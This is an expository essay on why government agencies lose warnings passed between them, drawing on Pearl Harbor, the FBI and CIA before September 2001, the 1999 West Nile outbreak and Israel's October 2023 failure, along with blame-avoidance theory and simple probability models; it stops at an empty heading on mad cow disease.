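# Why government agencies discount, withhold or ignore warnings from rival agencies

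## How a warning passes between agencies, and where it can be lost

Modern governments divide the work of watching for danger among many public bodies, such as intelligence services, armed forces, police, regulators and health authorities. The officials who learn of a threat often can't act on it themselves, so they have to warn another agency. Sometimes the warning never arrives, or it arrives and changes nothing. Historians, political scientists and official inquiries have studied these failures for decades, and much of their work goes back to the Japanese attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941.

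Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American intelligence officers in Washington could read Japan's top-secret codes, while the commanders who could have put ships and aircraft on alert were in Hawaii. Washington could send them vital information, yet the raid caught them unprepared. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter set out to explain how a country could have so many warnings and still be so unready.

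### The path and its four steps

A warning is a message that a specific harm is likely enough to call for action. It has to get through four steps: someone recognises a danger, that person's agency warns an agency that could act, officials there judge how much weight the warning deserves, and they act.

Once an agency recognizes a danger, its warning can be lost in three ways. The agency can withhold the warning by not passing it on. The agency that receives it can discount it, giving it less weight than the evidence merits, or ignore it and do nothing. None of these terms covers a failure to recognize the danger, because an official who sees no danger has no warning to withhold.

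Discounting and withholding, as used here, do not include honest judgments about a warning. Officials who give a weakly supported report little weight have not discounted it, even if the harm later occurs, and an analyst who holds a report for a day may be checking it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats sending a warning as a decision under uncertainty. The analyst can alert the decision maker now or wait for clearer information while the crisis continues to develop.

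Rival agencies are public bodies of one government that compete for tasks, budget, authority or credit. When a warning between such agencies is lost, researchers and inquiries most often blame five mechanisms. An agency's mission mainly affects whether its staff recognise a danger, since people who work towards one goal may not see a danger that belongs to another. Classification, the rules that keep information secret, affects whether the warning is sent. Blame and credit affect both whether it is sent and how the receiver judges it, because a warning can expose the sender's mistakes or leave the receiver answerable for what happens next. Perceived credibility also affects how the receiver judges the warning. Fear for jurisdiction, meaning the tasks and decisions over which an agency has recognised authority, mostly affects the last step, because accepting a rival's warning may mean giving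 up part of the work.

Small losses at each step compound. If 70 per cent of sound warnings get through each of the four steps, only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent, get through them all. The 70 per cent is illustrative, but the multiplication holds for any figures, as long as each counts only the warnings that reached that step. Even at 90 per cent a step, agencies lose about a third. If a reform, such as a law making every agency share its files, fixed one step completely and left the other three at 70 per cent, only 34 per cent of sound warnings would get through.

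Real chains usually have more than four links, because a message also goes up through several desks inside each agency. Acquisition Talk's blog post on military procurement, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), uses the same arithmetic to show that a process of 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds 36.6 per cent of the time.

This calculation covers only sound warnings. If officials make it easier for warnings to pass every step, more false ones will get through too, a problem discussed below.

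### Why governments keep overlapping agencies

A government can guard against losing a warning in one reporting chain by running a second chain alongside it. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, a 1969 paper by the political scientist Martin Landau, made this case. It described an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft, which Landau called "a very redundant system". The paper also drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that adding spare parts can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. Each spare multiplies down the chance that everything fails at once, so a few spares can greatly improve reliability. Administrators of the time wanted organisations in which no two units did the same job, but Landau argued that such an organisation has to be perfect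 to be safe.

In the example above, one chain delivers 24 per cent of sound warnings. Two independent chains would deliver at least one copy of a warning 42 per cent of the time, and three would do so 56 per cent of the time. Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, developed the argument in the 1980s through studies of public agencies that worked in parallel. On this view, the government pays for duplicate work in quiet years as insurance, so that one agency may catch what another misses.

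Official auditors tend to see the cost of overlap between agencies more clearly than the protection it provides. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists overlaps every year, and its *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) contains 97 new proposals, with possible future benefits of $100 billion or more. Not all of the overlap was planned as a safeguard. In *Implementing Change*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2011) observes that policymakers usually respond to a perceived failure by creating a new agency and seldom close an old one.

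The insurance argument holds only if the agencies are independent, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are. First, agencies can share a blind spot. In 1941 American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, and another agency with the same belief would have added little. Second, agencies react to one another, unlike aircraft parts. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy had taken each agency's conduct as fixed and so left out competition and collective action problems, in which each party leaves a shared task to the others. The economist Thomas Schelling had already noted this tendency to leave tasks to others in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, where he wrote that surprise includes the contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy's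 *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Two agencies with overlapping tasks compete almost by definition, because they draw on the same budget and public credit, and the success of either is an argument for giving it the whole job. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018), which summarises work by the scholars Farber and O'Connell, gives two American examples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shares responsibility for food safety with the Department of Agriculture, and the FDA is also at odds with the Drug Enforcement Administration over drug approvals. Zegart credits competition with sharper analysis and some protection against groupthink. But she adds that intelligence agencies, unlike firms, do not compete under threat of closure, so weak practices can persist in one agency for years while another has better ones.

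Rivalry between agencies gives a government a second, separate look at a danger, but it also gives officials on each side reasons to keep what they find to themselves. Merging the agencies removes both. The political scientist Richard Betts made this point about the joint intelligence centres that a US commission recommended in 2005. The centres would bring the reports into one place, but they would also diminish competitive analysis, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of his book of the same name.

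### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter attributed the surprise at Pearl Harbor to the difficulty of telling signals from noise, terms she borrowed from communications engineering, and not to villains or a missing file. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. American analysts had intelligence that pointed to Pearl Harbor. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article, they also had intelligence that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered their guard.

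Whether a report stands out from the noise depends partly on which analysts work together. Zegart describes an example by Bendor and Thomas Hammond in which everyone is honest, competent and willing to share. Nine analysts each watch one kind of terrorist group in one region. An analyst raises an alarm if the groups seem to be becoming more active and otherwise reports that all is quiet.

| Region | Groups tied to al-Qaeda | Groups tied to Iran | Groups tied to neither |
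|---|---|---|---|
| A | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| B | alarm | quiet | quiet |
| C | quiet | alarm | quiet |

In a hypothetical agency, three bureau chiefs each supervise three analysts. A chief passes on a concern only if at least two of the three analysts raise one, and the director alerts the president only if at least two of the three chiefs do. Five of the nine analysts raise an alarm. If each bureau covers a region, the chief for region A hears three alarms and the other two chiefs hear one each, so only one chief passes on a concern and the president hears nothing. If each bureau covers a type of group, the chiefs for al-Qaeda and for Iran each hear two alarms, so both pass on a concern and the director alerts the president. The analysts file the same nine reports in both cases. An investigator who later found the five alarms in the files might well suspect rivalry or secrecy, though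 there was none in this example.

### What hindsight does to the record

Knowing how the story ended also handicaps the investigator. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports an experiment that measured this effect. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and were given four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, so most of these students received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

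Students who had not been told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the test. In every one, students who had read an ending thought it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One line in the passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

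In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known without it. They also overestimated what other people had known, the error most likely to mislead an inquiry into what officials should have seen. According to *I knew it all along*, his 1977 work found that telling people about the bias and instructing them to avoid it did not eliminate it.

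Some of the change may be legitimate learning. Fischhoff granted that an outcome can teach people something true about the forces at work, though he doubted that this explained his results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. A separate experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a gap close to Fischhoff's, with people rating the actual outcome 61 per cent likely under hindsight instructions and 50 per cent likely under foresight instructions. The effect is probably real and moderate in size. It is enough to make a doubtful warning look fairly good, but would not by itself make a worthless report look compelling.

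### Why some failures will happen anyway

Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued from cases like Pearl Harbor that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgment wavers, and the reforms that follow one disaster fade before the next. He also placed the main fault late in a warning's path, with the leaders who receive it. In his reading of the major failures, analysts had usually detected the relevant facts, and leaders heard correct estimates and dismissed them. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems as they solve old ones.

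His notes contain the best illustrations. A British Foreign Office researcher, who served from 1903 to 1950, reputedly boasted that he had denied every prediction of war and "was only wrong twice". His forecasts were excellent on average but useless as warnings. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. When none came in May, David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, lost standing with his colleagues, and in October he was right but could not persuade them. Even a correct warning can ruin the reputation of the person who gave it, since an attacker who learns that surprise has been lost may call off the attack.

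Betts's argument is stronger for warnings that reached senior officials than for warnings that never left the agency holding them, because he was writing about attacks and military estimates, where the evidence usually did reach someone senior. His argument does not show that agencies must keep failing to pass warnings on, and a government can improve how they do so without claiming to prevent every surprise. But it does rule out treating every disaster that followed a recorded warning as proof of misconduct.

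*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, urges commanders to write plans that ambiguous warnings can set in motion. Such plans lead to more action on false warnings, which can do great harm. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that was badly wrong. Betts, quoted in a review of his later book in The American Interest (2007), nonetheless held that "it was the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". By the same standard, officials who gave little weight to a true warning may also have judged properly.

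The known cases over-represent failures, because people investigate disasters. Thwarted attacks are far more numerous but attract less attention, according to the introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Anyone who works back from a disaster will nearly always find a warning. To show that officials discounted it, they have to establish what other reports the officials had at the time and how often similar reports had come to nothing.

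## Warnings that fall outside an agency's mission

Before officials weigh a warning against other reports, one of them has to decide that it concerns their agency. A tax official who reads that a bridge is unsafe may believe it and still do nothing, because bridges are not the tax office's business. Real cases are seldom this clear. The law that set up an agency partly defines its business, but its staff also have their own idea of what the agency is for, and they use that idea to decide which warnings concern them.

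### What its members think an agency is for

In the revised edition of *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Morton Halperin, Priscilla Clapp and Arnold Kanter argue that departments and their officials have interests to protect, and that a policy that looks coordinated may be a shaky compromise between them. Halperin used the term "organizational essence" for the dominant group's view of what an agency's missions and capabilities should be. Officials defend this essence first when money or authority is at stake.

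Halperin gives the example of the US Air Force, whose leaders in the early Cold War thought its essence was flying combat aircraft, above all bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. The service also flew transport aircraft and looked after missiles, but that work did not define it. An agency's essence can change when another group takes over, and in the Air Force fighter pilots eventually displaced bomber pilots in the top posts.

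James Q. Wilson (1989) started with operators, the front-line staff who do an agency's basic work. He drew on studies of the CIA, the Postal Service, the public schools and other bodies to argue that each agency builds its own culture around its critical tasks. He said that an agency has a sense of mission when its culture is "widely shared and warmly endorsed by operators and managers" (quoted in the paper *U.S. Forest Service*).

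The Forest Service was one of Wilson's examples. Its first chief, Gifford Pinchot, built it around professional forestry and the belief that public land belongs to everyone and that government should manage its use. Rangers who worked alone, far from Washington, tended to make the decisions their chief would have made, because they had trained in the same profession and believed in the same purpose.

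The two ideas lead to different expectations about warnings. Officials outside an agency's dominant group may know its essence well and resent it, so one of them may see a danger, argue that it matters and lose. In an agency with a strong sense of mission, there may be nobody to make that argument, because field staff see the work as their director does. A new director with new priorities might solve the first problem quickly but would make little difference to the second. Wilson thought a sense of mission was mostly an advantage, because staff who believe in their work need less supervision. But he also saw that tasks outside the culture get less energy and money than tasks within it.

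Halperin's term "essence" is easy to stretch. Ahne and McBrien use it in *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War* to help explain why the United States did not foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to prolong the stalemate between Israel and the Arab states until the Arabs moderated their demands. The State Department wanted a settlement soon because it feared that tensions would escalate. Kissinger stalled through a secret channel to Egypt, and he or his senior staff screened the intelligence that reached Nixon. Ahne and McBrien treat this as a clash between the State Department's essence and Kissinger's own.

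But Kissinger was one man with the president's confidence, and his power to screen reports explains most of what they describe. Israel's intelligence service was also surprised, though it had no part in his quarrel with the State Department. An essence has to be a belief that a group held before the dispute began, and an outsider has to be able to identify it from evidence other than the decision it is meant to explain. Otherwise, any bad decision could be attributed to an essence.

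### How a mission sorts incoming messages

An agency hires people who suit its main task and promotes those who do it well. After twenty years those people run the agency, and they choose their successors by the same standard. This can exclude people with other skills even if nobody intends it. For example, a police force run by good detectives will recognise a promising detective more easily than a promising statistician.

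The main task also determines what records staff keep. Detectives open a file for each crime, a veterinary laboratory keeps records by species, and an army tracks the enemy's units. A message on some other subject has no obvious file, so its recipient can't easily compare it with earlier ones like it. Two reports that would be alarming together may stay in separate files for years.

If no desk is responsible for a warning's subject, each official who reads the warning can assume that it belongs to another desk. Many officials may therefore read it without anyone acting on it or rejecting it.

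An agency is especially likely to treat a warning as outside its mission when it comes from another agency, because the sender describes the threat in its own categories. An intelligence service may report that a group of men with certain connections seems to be preparing something. A detective wants to know what crime they have committed and what evidence would stand up in court. If the report doesn't include this, he may put it aside, perhaps without noticing that it is a warning, and by the standards of detective work he is right to do so.

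Orders from the top do not necessarily help. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), an essay on Wilson's book, summarizes his argument that officials at different levels of an agency have different roles and incentives, and that problems get missed when these do not fit together. Front-line operators create the culture through their daily work and what they teach newcomers. A director can announce that a new danger is now a priority while the operators carry on with the work they know.

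None of this requires rivalry, as the example of the nine honest analysts showed. Bendor and Hammond (1992) point out in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that even colleagues who share a goal and reason perfectly have to decide who should tell what to whom.

A narrow mission also helps an agency do its work. Officials who followed up every warning would neglect the danger they are paid to watch, so they can reasonably put aside most warnings outside their field. Their inaction is harder to defend if they could see that a warning mattered to someone else and did not try to pass it on, and harder still if their own agency had officially taken on the danger and they went on working as before.

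### The FBI and the CIA before September 2001

The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but according to Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, only 6 per cent of its staff were working on counterterrorism when al-Qaeda attacked on 11 September 2001. New agents still got more time for vacation than for counterterrorism training. Weeks before the attacks, a secret internal review gave all 56 of the bureau's US field offices failing grades in counterterrorism.

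Zegart traces this to FBI agents' belief that their job was to solve crimes, with success meaning an arrest and a conviction. That work is local and looks backwards, because an office opens a case after something has happened and its agents collect what a prosecutor will need. Intelligence analysts were supposed to look across many cases for patterns that might never lead to an arrest. Agents saw little use for analysts, and most of those the bureau had were not qualified.

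The FBI's record-keeping suited its agents, some of whom kept case files in shoe boxes. The bureau's computers could not search its files for the phrase "flight training school", and Louis Freeh, the director, had the computer removed from his office because he never used it. An FBI official described the attitude to Zegart as "real men don't type", meaning that a real agent needed only a notebook, a pen and a gun.

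In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, could be training terrorists at American flight schools. The memo never reached the FBI's leaders or any other intelligence agency. That summer, FBI agents in Minneapolis were convinced that Zacarias Moussaoui, a foreign student at a flight school, was planning an attack with a large aircraft, but headquarters refused to seek a warrant to search his computer files. The bureau's culture can account for only part of that refusal, because officials at headquarters were also arguing about what the law required for a warrant. Culture better explains what happened to the Phoenix memo. The memo described a pattern and named no crime, and few people at the bureau had the job of looking for patterns.

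For forty years the CIA had watched foreign governments abroad, and keeping foreign terrorists out of the United States had not been part of its job. Before the September 11 attacks, it had no formal training or settled procedure for identifying dangerous terrorists and warning other agencies about them before they reached the country. One CIA employee later told congressional investigators that putting such people on the State Department's watch list was "not incumbent" even on the unit that tracked bin Laden. The agency knew of two of the future hijackers, though secrecy also affected what happened to that information.

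Zegart counts 11 opportunities that the CIA missed and 12 that the FBI missed before the September 11 attacks. These counts are subject to hindsight because they leave out leads that looked equally good at the time and led nowhere. Her second count is less open to this objection because it concerns advice given before the attacks. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism made more than 500 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. The government successfully carried out 35 of the 340 and took no action on 268.

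Even so, some of those recommendations may have been bad or too expensive, and nobody knows what share of such advice governments usually follow. Zegart blames culture, but she gives equal weight to promotion rules that rewarded officials for staying inside their own agency and to an intelligence system in which nobody had the power to match money to priorities. An agency's mission influences its promotion rules, but weak central authority is a separate problem.

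Her best evidence for the effect of mission is that the agencies changed little after their leaders had changed their minds. In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote that the United States was at war with bin Laden and that his officials should spare no people or resources. He tried and failed to enlarge the CIA's Counterterrorist Center dramatically, and on 11 September 2001 it had five analysts assigned to bin Laden. Overall spending still favoured electronic surveillance, which was ideal for counting Soviet warheads, over the human sources who might have got inside a terrorist group. Wilson's account would predict this. If a dominant group's outlook had been the main obstacle, a director who had declared war should have been able to move more people.

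### Dying birds in New York

The FBI and the CIA were old competitors, so it is hard to separate the effects of mission and rivalry in their case. The effect of mission is easier to see in a 1999 disease outbreak in New York, because the agencies involved had little reason to compete.

That summer, crows began to die in Queens, a borough of New York City. On 23 August a doctor at a Queens hospital reported two patients with unusual brain inflammation to the city health department, whose staff soon found more cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency for human disease, tested samples from the patients. On 3 September officials announced that the cause was St Louis encephalitis, a virus that mosquitoes spread, and the city started spraying.

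Birds were also dying at the Bronx Zoo. Tracey McNamara, the zoo's chief pathologist, suspected that the birds and the patients had the same disease. If so, the official diagnosis of St Louis encephalitis was probably wrong, because that disease rarely makes birds ill. Eastern equine encephalitis, another American virus that mosquitoes carry, does kill birds, but it is especially deadly to emus and the zoo's emus were healthy. This suggested that a different disease was responsible.

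McNamara's evidence about a human epidemic came from dead flamingos, but the CDC dealt with people. The Department of Agriculture had a laboratory in Iowa that tested animals, but it worked mainly for farmers, and state wildlife officials handled wild crows. The Iowa scientists grew a virus from the zoo's birds, could not identify it and sent it to the CDC. In late September CDC scientists found that it was West Nile virus or a close relative, which no one had ever detected in the Western Hemisphere. A university laboratory that had examined brain tissue from patients reached the same answer at about the same time. Officials counted 62 human cases that year, including seven deaths.

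The Government Accountability Office concluded in a 2000 report that it had taken too long to connect the two outbreaks, and that public health and animal health agencies needed closer links. Nobody had withheld anything, McNamara had pressed her case, and each laboratory had done the work it was set up to do. The CDC's scientists were trying to learn which of the viruses known in North America had infected the patients, and they did not see dead birds as evidence on that question.

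The CDC also made the mistake because the two viruses are related, and a patient's antibodies to one can react in a test for the other. If it had paid more attention to birds, it might still have made the wrong diagnosis at first, but it would probably have doubted that diagnosis sooner. The delay was about three weeks and seems to have done little harm, because mosquitoes spread both viruses and the city was already spraying for mosquitoes. If the disease had called for a different response, the same delay could have caused many deaths.

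### A raid plan and two agencies

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. More than a year earlier, Israeli military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, for such a raid. The army and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, each investigated their own conduct and published summaries in February and March 2025.

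The army's investigators found that intelligence officers had regarded the plan as an ambition beyond Hamas's means. Commanders had prepared for much smaller raids at a few points along the border and had treated Gaza as a secondary front behind Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The failure was mainly one of judgment, because officers had received and understood the plan but did not believe it.

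Shin Bet's investigators found that the service had received versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had never turned it into a scenario that Israel should prepare for. They said that Shin Bet, whose job was to stop terrorist attacks, had kept treating Hamas as a terrorist group after Hamas had built something closer to an army. They also found that it was unclear whether Shin Bet or the army was responsible for warning of a war with Hamas.

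Such a mission can shape how an agency responds to a warning. The night before the attack, Shin Bet noticed signs of unusual activity in Gaza and sent a small counterterrorism team to southern Israel. This was a sensible precaution against a few infiltrators, but thousands of attackers crossed the border the next morning.

There are two reasons to be careful with Shin Bet's account. The army plainly had the duty to defend the border and it had the plan, so there was an agency to receive the warning. At most, the two agencies had not assigned the job of saying that a war was coming. Shin Bet was also investigating itself, and blaming an unclear boundary is more comfortable than admitting bad judgment because it spreads the fault across two agencies. Still, the finding is plausible, since the agencies had divided their work before Hamas became a different kind of enemy.

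### Interests or expertise

Two explanations fit these cases. Officials may neglect what lies outside their mission because attending to it would lose their group money and standing, or because their expertise is in other things. The first explanation owes much to Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis. One of Allison's models treats policy as the outcome of bargaining between officials with conflicting goals, and people often summarise it as "where you stand depends on where you sit". Bendor and Hammond object that Allison leaves his models' assumptions unclear, including how rational the officials are supposed to be. They add that the difficulties of coordination would be easier to understand if theorists first studied officials who share goals.

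Edward Rhodes tested the interest explanation in 1994 on a case that ought to have favoured it. The US Navy has three powerful groups of officers, in aircraft, submarines and surface ships, and the admiral at its head comes from one of them. If each group pursued its own interest, the Navy should have spent more on submarines under a submariner and more on aircraft under an aviator. Rhodes compared the Navy's budgets with the backgrounds of the admirals in charge and found little sign of this. Ideas about what a navy is for and how it would fight explained its budget choices better.

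This result counts against the crudest version of essence, which treats it as the self-interest of whichever faction is in charge. It counts much less against Wilson's idea, because a shared belief about what the Navy is for is close to what he meant by a sense of mission. Budgeting is also very different from handling warnings. Congress and civilian officials have a large say in what the Navy buys and may restrain an admiral who favours his friends, but nobody supervises what a busy officer reads or puts aside in the same way.

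A study of the private advice that presidents received in the Cold War covers 61 crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, in which a president and his advisers considered using force. It draws on 382 documents, mostly memos to the president and records of meetings he attended, with 176 speakers. A computer program trained on 475 hand-classified passages scored each agency's advice in each crisis from 0 to 1. Advice about an adversary's politics, such as its leaders' resolve, scored higher, and advice about its forces scored lower.

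State Department advisers talked more about politics than advisers from other agencies. Their scores on this measure were at least 0.09 higher, against an average of 0.55, and the gap was wider compared with military and Defense Department advisers alone. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while State Department officials considered how the Soviet Union would react and how North Korea might answer a diplomatic approach.

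Yet the agencies did not consistently favour different policies. Civilian officials from the State and Defense Departments took much the same position in nearly half of the crises. The Defense Department was more aggressive in 30 per cent and the State Department in 25 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. So knowing an adviser's agency helped a president a good deal in predicting which subjects the adviser would raise, but hardly at all in predicting whether the adviser would want to fight.

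State Department advisers also sounded less sure of themselves. Words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility", made up 5.6 per cent of their advice and 5.0 per cent of everyone else's. The evidence for this is weaker, as the margin of error for the difference almost includes zero, but the difference makes sense because a foreign government's supporters are harder to count than its army's tanks. In 1965, before the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, while a senior State Department official told the president that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were uncertain. A leader who takes confidence as a sign of quality will tend to give political warnings too little weight.

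The study is a limited guide to warnings between agencies because its advisers were speaking to the president, who had chosen them, could check what they said and could dismiss them. Most warnings pass between officials far below that level, where nobody with authority over both agencies is listening, and self-interest may count for more there. A preliminary look at internal messages from Cambodia's seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 found the same division of subjects between the State and Defense Departments, but a single crisis is weak evidence.

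If the finding holds more widely, a leader who shuts out an agency, whatever he thinks of its policies, loses warnings about the dangers its staff know how to see. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush gave the State Department little part in the deliberations. Administration officials expected Iraq to become stable soon after Saddam Hussein fell. They were most wrong about Iraqi public opinion, the country's sectarian divisions and the strength of its institutions, the subjects the State Department could have told them most about.

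## How blame and credit shape what agencies pass on and accept

An official who recognizes a danger and knows which agency could act on it may still have personal reasons to keep quiet. If the warning proves false, colleagues will remember who sent it. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

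Evidence about voters only partly supports Weaver. American governors lose votes when unemployment rises and gain few when it falls, as he would expect. But voters seem to reward governments for expanding welfare benefits about as much as they punish governments for cutting them.

Weaver wrote about people who face elections. Most officials who handle warnings do not, but they do have careers and reputations. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) applies Weaver's idea to officeholders in general, because blame can keep any of them from being promoted or pursuing their policies. The imbalance between blame and credit is probably larger for warnings than for ordinary policies. The public has nobody to thank when a warning helps to prevent a disaster, because it sees no disaster, but if an official withholds a warning and the disaster happens, an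 inquiry may find the warning in the files.

### Three strategies, before and after the event

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three strategies. As Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) define them in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, presentational strategies use excuses, justifications or spin to try to change how people see a problem. Agency strategies limit an official's formal responsibility, usually by delegating the task to another body. Policy strategies use rules that remove discretion, so that nobody appears to have made a choice.

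Suppose a customs laboratory finds traces of poison in imported cough syrup, and the national drug regulator needs to know. An official at the laboratory could play the finding down by calling it an "anomalous reading" on page nine of a quarterly report. She could refer it to a joint committee, which would then be responsible for it. Or she could cite a rule that only results confirmed by a second laboratory may be shared. The regulator's staff can use the same methods. They can call the result preliminary, refer it to the same committee, or say their procedures require a sample they took themselves.

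Any of these steps may also be good practice. A rule about second tests prevents false alarms, so an honest chemist can follow it for that reason, but a chemist who doesn't want to be involved can also use it as an excuse.

Hood and colleagues point out that agency and policy strategies can deflect blame only if they are in place before trouble starts. Afterwards, officials are left mostly with presentation. Hinterleitner and Sager build on this difference using Machiavelli's fox, who recognises traps, and his lion, who frightens off wolves. Before an event, officials acting like the fox try to make it less likely to attract blame, and arrange for others to share the blame if it does. They need to know where the risks lie and have the formal authority to move responsibilities around. The drawback is that officials who delegate a decision can't easily claim credit when it goes well. After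 the event, officials acting like the lion fight in public with every means available and face no such trade-off.

Avoiding blame before an event does more damage to warnings than avoiding it afterwards, because someone could still act on them. It is also harder to study. Hinterleitner and Sager note that if it works very well, blameworthy events hardly ever occur, so researchers have little to observe. They suggest comparing policy fields that carry different risks of blame, or working back from an arrangement to people's reasons for creating it.

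Without that work, an investigator who finds that a rule kept a warning inside one agency can't conclude that somebody wrote the rule for that purpose. Officials protect themselves with arrangements designed to do so, but also with ones that already existed. Boerbaitz raises a similar objection in a review of Hood's *The Blame Game*, published under the same title. A director who hands decisions to an expert board may want better decisions or a scapegoat, and an outsider can seldom tell which.

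### The sender's choice in numbers

A calculation shows why an official might withhold a warning even though she would be blamed far more for withholding a true warning than for passing on a false one. Suppose she holds a report of a harm that another agency could prevent, and the report is true with probability p. If she passes it on and it proves false, she receives blame F. If she withholds it and it proves true, she receives the much larger blame M, but only if someone discovers that she had it, which happens with probability d. If she cares only about blame, she will pass the warning on when p × d × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.

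If, for illustration, the report has a 5 per cent chance of being true (p = 0.05), M is 100 and F is 2, her expected loss from passing the warning on is 0.95 × 2, or 1.9. Her expected loss from withholding it depends on the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery (d) | Expected blame for withholding | Expected blame for passing on | What she does | Least likely warning she would pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
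| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | withholds | 6.3 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | passes it on | 3.8 per cent |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | passes it on | 2.0 per cent |

The last column comes from solving the inequality for p, which gives p > F ÷ (F + d × M). An official certain of discovery would pass on any warning with more than a 2 per cent chance of being true. If the chance of discovery were 0.3, she would withhold any warning with less than about a 6 per cent chance of being true, including many reports of serious harms that the other agency would want to hear about.

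Her choice at 0.3 is close, so modest changes would reverse it. She would pass the warning on if the chance of discovery rose above 0.38, if the blame for a false alarm fell from 2 to below about 1.6, or if the blame for withholding rose from 100 to about 127. Harsher punishment looks like the easiest of these changes to make, but it may work badly because officials have some control over whether anyone finds out. If the government doubled M to 200 and officials responded by keeping fewer notes, so that d halved to 0.15, the expected blame for withholding would still be 1.5.

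Delegation and committees weaken the incentive further by dividing the blame. Suppose five officials saw the report and would share the blame equally if it came out. Each faces an M of 20. Even if discovery is certain, each official's expected blame for withholding is only 1.0, so all five keep quiet.

A reward for true warnings would help. If d is 0.3, she would need to expect credit worth more than 8 for a true warning, which is four times the blame for a false one. She may not expect that much, because a warning that prevents the harm can look like a false alarm.

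The calculation leaves out conscience, and it counts the harm itself only to the extent that a larger harm brings more blame. Many officials would pass on a warning, whatever the consequences for themselves, because they do not want people to die. The calculation describes only the pressure that blame adds to an official's other motives. That pressure is strongest when the danger seems unlikely and nobody else knows about the report.

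### What a warning does to the agency that receives it

According to Hinterleitner and Sager, the public blames someone only if it perceives a loss and holds that person responsible for it. A written warning in an agency's files does much to establish responsibility before any loss occurs. Until the warning arrived, officials could truthfully say that nobody had told them. Afterwards they have to act or be ready to explain why they didn't, and they can't count on the warning staying hidden, because the sender has a copy.

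Receiving agencies therefore have a reason to keep a warning from becoming official. They may prefer a phone call to a memo, ask for more evidence before they log anything, or reply that a third agency is responsible. Once the warning is on file, they are more likely to take an easy, visible precaution, such as holding a meeting or sending a circular to field offices, because they can point to it later whether or not it reduces the danger.

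Blame can also make senders warn too often, because a warning on another agency's files protects the agency that sent it. Suppose the blame for a false alarm is only 0.1, because few people mind one more circular, and the chance of discovery is 0.9. By the same formula, the official now passes on anything with a better than one in 900 chance of being true. The burden falls almost entirely on the officials who receive hundreds of these reports, and they would be right to give each one little weight. They may then also discount a well-founded warning from the same agency.

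Both habits are inferred from the incentives and are hard to document, partly because an official who asks for a telephone call leaves no memo. But a warning written mainly to protect its sender tends to go to many recipients, with no estimate of how likely the harm is and no suggestion of what anyone should do.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

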